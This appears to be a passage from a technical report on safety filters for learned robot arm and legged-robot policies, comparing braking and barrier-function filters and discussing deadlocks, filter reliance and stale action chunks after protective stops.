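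In a sorting task, a Franka Research 3 arm put red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones. The arm succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 runs with the braking filter and 43 per cent with the barrier-function filter. After the barrier-function filter pushed the arm aside, the policy usually needed a few seconds to recover, if it recovered at all. That filter's success rate was still far above the 4 per cent it had in simulation, so the simulated result is probably not typical of barrier-function filters.

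Römer and colleagues also tested the braking filter in two tasks that allow gentle contact. In one, the arm took blocks from a person's moving hand. In the other, it put a fork into a mouth, and the counted runs used a printed face.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with braking filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
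| Handover, SmolVLA (a small VLA) | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |
| **Average** | **79%** | **80%** |

Without the filter, the policies completed 79 per cent of the tasks, but every run broke a safety constraint, and the arm was in violation 56 per cent of the time on average. With the filter, the researchers recorded no violations. The check assumes the worst possible movement by the person, so a violation does not mean that the arm hit anyone.

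The averages cover 120 runs with the filter and 120 without. That is enough to rule out a collapse like the one in the barrier-function simulations, but with so few runs, the filter could still lower the true success rate by up to about 9 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Why the policy received no velocity

In Römer and colleagues' tests on the real arm, the policies received camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so a stopped arm produced much the same input as one moving through the same position. If a policy also received velocities, a standstill halfway to the box would itself be unfamiliar, because the demonstrators rarely stopped there.

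Velocity is a tempting input because human movement is smooth, so the current velocity predicts the next one well. A network can learn to rely on this pattern instead of the image. In a simple model, the policy's next velocity is

$$v_{k+1} = \kappa\, v_k + (1-\kappa)\,u$$

where $u$ is the velocity that the image alone would suggest and $\kappa$ is the weight on the current velocity. If a filter has stopped the arm and $\kappa$ is 0.9, the arm regains 65 per cent of its intended speed after ten inferences, or two seconds at five inferences a second. If $\kappa$ is 1, the arm never moves again, even after the person has left.

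Stopping the arm could also trigger the wrong action. If the arm stopped in the demonstrations only to open or close its gripper, the policy may do the same at any stop. An arm that has stopped for someone passing below might then drop its load.

The study does not directly test whether leaving out velocity helps. In the simulations, the policy received the tool and object positions from the last two timesteps, which are enough to calculate velocity, and braking still barely hurt its performance. Those stops may have been too short to cause trouble. A developer who wants to use velocity or a history of images should include pauses in the demonstrations and test the policy with stops of several seconds.

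### Obstacles that do not move away

Braking along the path works when a person soon moves out of the way. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection. Römer, whose earlier study left stationary obstacles to future work, is a co-author.

Huang and colleagues instead used a barrier-function filter that can steer the arm round an obstacle, and prepared the policy for such detours. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA VLA, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 that were more ordinary ones, varied routes with no obstacle blocking the way, or routes around an obstacle. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct route. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs that succeeded, and the last three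 columns count only runs without a collision.

| Policy and task | No filter, collisions ignored | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied routes | Filter, routes around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, drawer | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and hit nothing with it. With the filter on, however, π0.5 almost never finished the task unless its training included other routes. The filter reduced GR00T N1.5's task completion less, so the effect of an intervention also depends on the policy. The varied routes helped even though the demonstrators had not planned them around any obstacle, so training on them is useful when nobody knows in advance what will block the way.

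The filter in these results depends on a camera and a neural object detector, and it protects only the end of the arm. None of the 240 filtered runs in the table had a collision, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That is good for a research filter but far too little evidence for a safety function. The obstacles were also stationary, whereas a person may step into the arm's detour.

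An integrator can combine the two methods by having the arm brake along its path for people and detour only around fixed objects. If people's safety depends on which method is used, that choice must not depend on unrated software.

### Whether policies come to rely on the filter

Some developers also run the filter during training, so that the policy learns what happens after a correction. This reduces the distribution shift, but the policy may learn to rely on the filter to brake. If the filter always stops the robot in time and training does not penalize corrections, the policy does as well by driving towards a wall at full speed as by slowing down early.

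Switching off a policy's safety filter shows how much the policy relies on it. Cinun and Hu (2026, *SAFTER*) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot crossing rooms full of obstacles. Their filter checks whether the robot could still come to rest safely over the next four seconds. They compared their method with three others, each tested with its own filter on and off. They counted collisions, falls and contact with the boundary wall as failures.

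| Training method | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Failures, filter off | Failures, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 95.1% | 99.7% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| SEA-Nav | 89.7% | 91.2% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| CBF-RL | 84.3% | 84.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| CBF-CF (filter checks only the current state) | 76.6% | 90.1% | 20.7% | 8.0% |

The SAFTER policy learned to avoid most obstacles by itself, since it succeeded in 95.1 per cent of runs without the filter. Switching off the filter added only 4.6 failures per 100 runs, but this made failures about 16 times as frequent, so a small drop in the success rate can be a large relative increase in failures. For CBF-CF, switching off the filter added more failures, 12.7 per 100 runs, but made them only 2.6 times as frequent.

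The 95.1 per cent also applies only to the maps used in training. On the most difficult unfamiliar map, the SAFTER robot failed in 38.6 per cent of runs even with its filter on. Teaching a policy to avoid its filter by penalising corrections during training does not always help. When Cinun and Hu removed the penalty, failures on that map fell to 20.6 per cent, but success on the easiest unfamiliar map dropped from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent.

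Adding a filter only after training can cause the opposite problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, simulated two four-legged robots in a game where one tries to reach a line and the other defends it. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision commits a violation and loses. One policy was trained without a filter in games that ended at the first violation. When they added a filter, its win rate fell from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent, while the share of games without a violation stayed at about 69 per cent. Results varied widely between training runs. In a second version of the game, the filter made all four such policies safer.

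Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the filter repeatedly interrupting the policies, which kept proposing unsafe actions in some states. A policy trained with the filter won 77.5 per cent of the games and avoided violations in 87.9 per cent. They did not test that policy with the filter off, so it is unclear whether it had learned to avoid unsafe actions or to rely on the filter to block them.

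A learned policy still needs a filter when it has been trained on varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 per cent of runs after training on varied routes, and in 65 per cent after training on routes around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent respectively.

On an industrial arm, a certified safety controller should still stop the robot if an unrated filter fails. But if the policy has learned to rely on the filter, the demand rate on the safety controller may jump when the filter fails. The integrator can measure the increase by running the policy behind a fence with the filter off.

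The policy can also receive data on how its commands were corrected without gaining control over the corrections. SAFTER's policy receives both the command it last proposed and the one the robot executed. A safety controller could similarly send the policy the active speed limit and stop status. The safety controller stays independent as long as the data travel only from it to the policy.

### Deadlock and repeated attempts

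In a deadlock, the policy keeps commanding a motion that the safety layer keeps blocking. Suppose the tool is at a plane that bounds the workspace and the policy commands it to move straight through. The closest permitted velocity is zero, so the arm stands still. The next image is almost identical to the last, and the policy gives the same command again.

Random variation in the policy's output can sometimes end a deadlock. If 2 per cent of new chunks lead round the obstacle and the policy produces five chunks a second, the arm gets free after about ten seconds on average. If every demonstration went straight ahead, the policy may almost never produce such a chunk, and waiting will not help. A deadlock can also involve a person, as when a worker waits for the arm to finish while the arm waits for the worker to leave.

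A policy can also get stuck without a safety filter. In one of Crosby and colleagues' simulated tasks, π0.5 often opened the wrong drawer and made no further progress before time ran out. When a robot stands still, a developer should therefore check whether the filter was blocking commands before concluding that the filter is the cause.

If the safety layer is a monitor that stops the robot, a deadlock becomes a series of protective stops. Someone clears the stop, the policy receives nearly the same image, and the arm drives into the same limit again. Each attempt is a new demand on the safety function and may bring a person back to the robot. The stop counter described earlier limits the number of attempts but does not resolve the deadlock.

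A timer outside the policy can detect a deadlock by comparing commanded and measured motion. If the policy has commanded movement for ten seconds and the tool has moved less than a centimetre, the timer can end the attempt. With all safety limits active, conventional software could then move the arm slowly back along its path to a posture from the demonstrations. It could let the policy try once more before calling an operator.

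Learned systems recover less predictably. Crosby and colleagues built a monitor that estimates whether the policy is still making progress and a planner that briefly takes over when it is not. In 3,000 simulated runs, this rescued 369 that would have failed and made 102 fail that would have succeeded. Productivity clearly improved, but the planner needs the same independent limits as the policy.

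### Old action chunks after a restart

When a safety controller stops the arm partway through an action chunk, the remaining setpoints may still be in a buffer. Suppose the arm is executing a chunk of 25 actions at 50 per second and stops after the tenth. The other 15 represent 0.3 seconds of motion, or 75 millimetres at 250 millimetres per second. If someone clears the stop five minutes later, those setpoints are still based on an image from before the stop, and a hand may now be on the tray.

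How the arm resumes after a stop depends on how the software stores the actions. If they are absolute positions and the playback clock kept running during the stop, the next setpoint may be 75 millimetres away. Reaching it in one 20-millisecond step would require a speed of 3.75 metres per second, so a speed limit would stop the arm again at once. If the actions are relative movements, the arm starts smoothly but from the wrong place. For example, if a worker pushed it 5 centimetres aside to free a sleeve, the rest of the motion will be 5 centimetres off.

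In the real-arm tests by Römer and colleagues, the policy supplied a new action chunk about every 0.2 seconds, and the software planned each one from the arm's current joint angles. This keeps old actions from accumulating while the arm brakes and resumes. The tests did not cover a restart after a protective stop, when the policy program may have paused or the drives may have lost power.

Emptying the buffer after a stop may not be enough. The method by Black and colleagues, described at the start, makes each new chunk continue the actions the robot has already committed to. Those committed actions must also be cleared, or the new chunk will begin with the old plan. Policies that use several past images also need to restart their image history, because the jump between images from before and after the stop can look like very fast motion.

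Once an authorised reset has cleared the stop, the software should delete all old actions and images, take a new image and run a complete inference before it requests motion. Testers can check this by moving the tray during a stop and confirming that the robot's first movement after the restart is towards the tray's new position.
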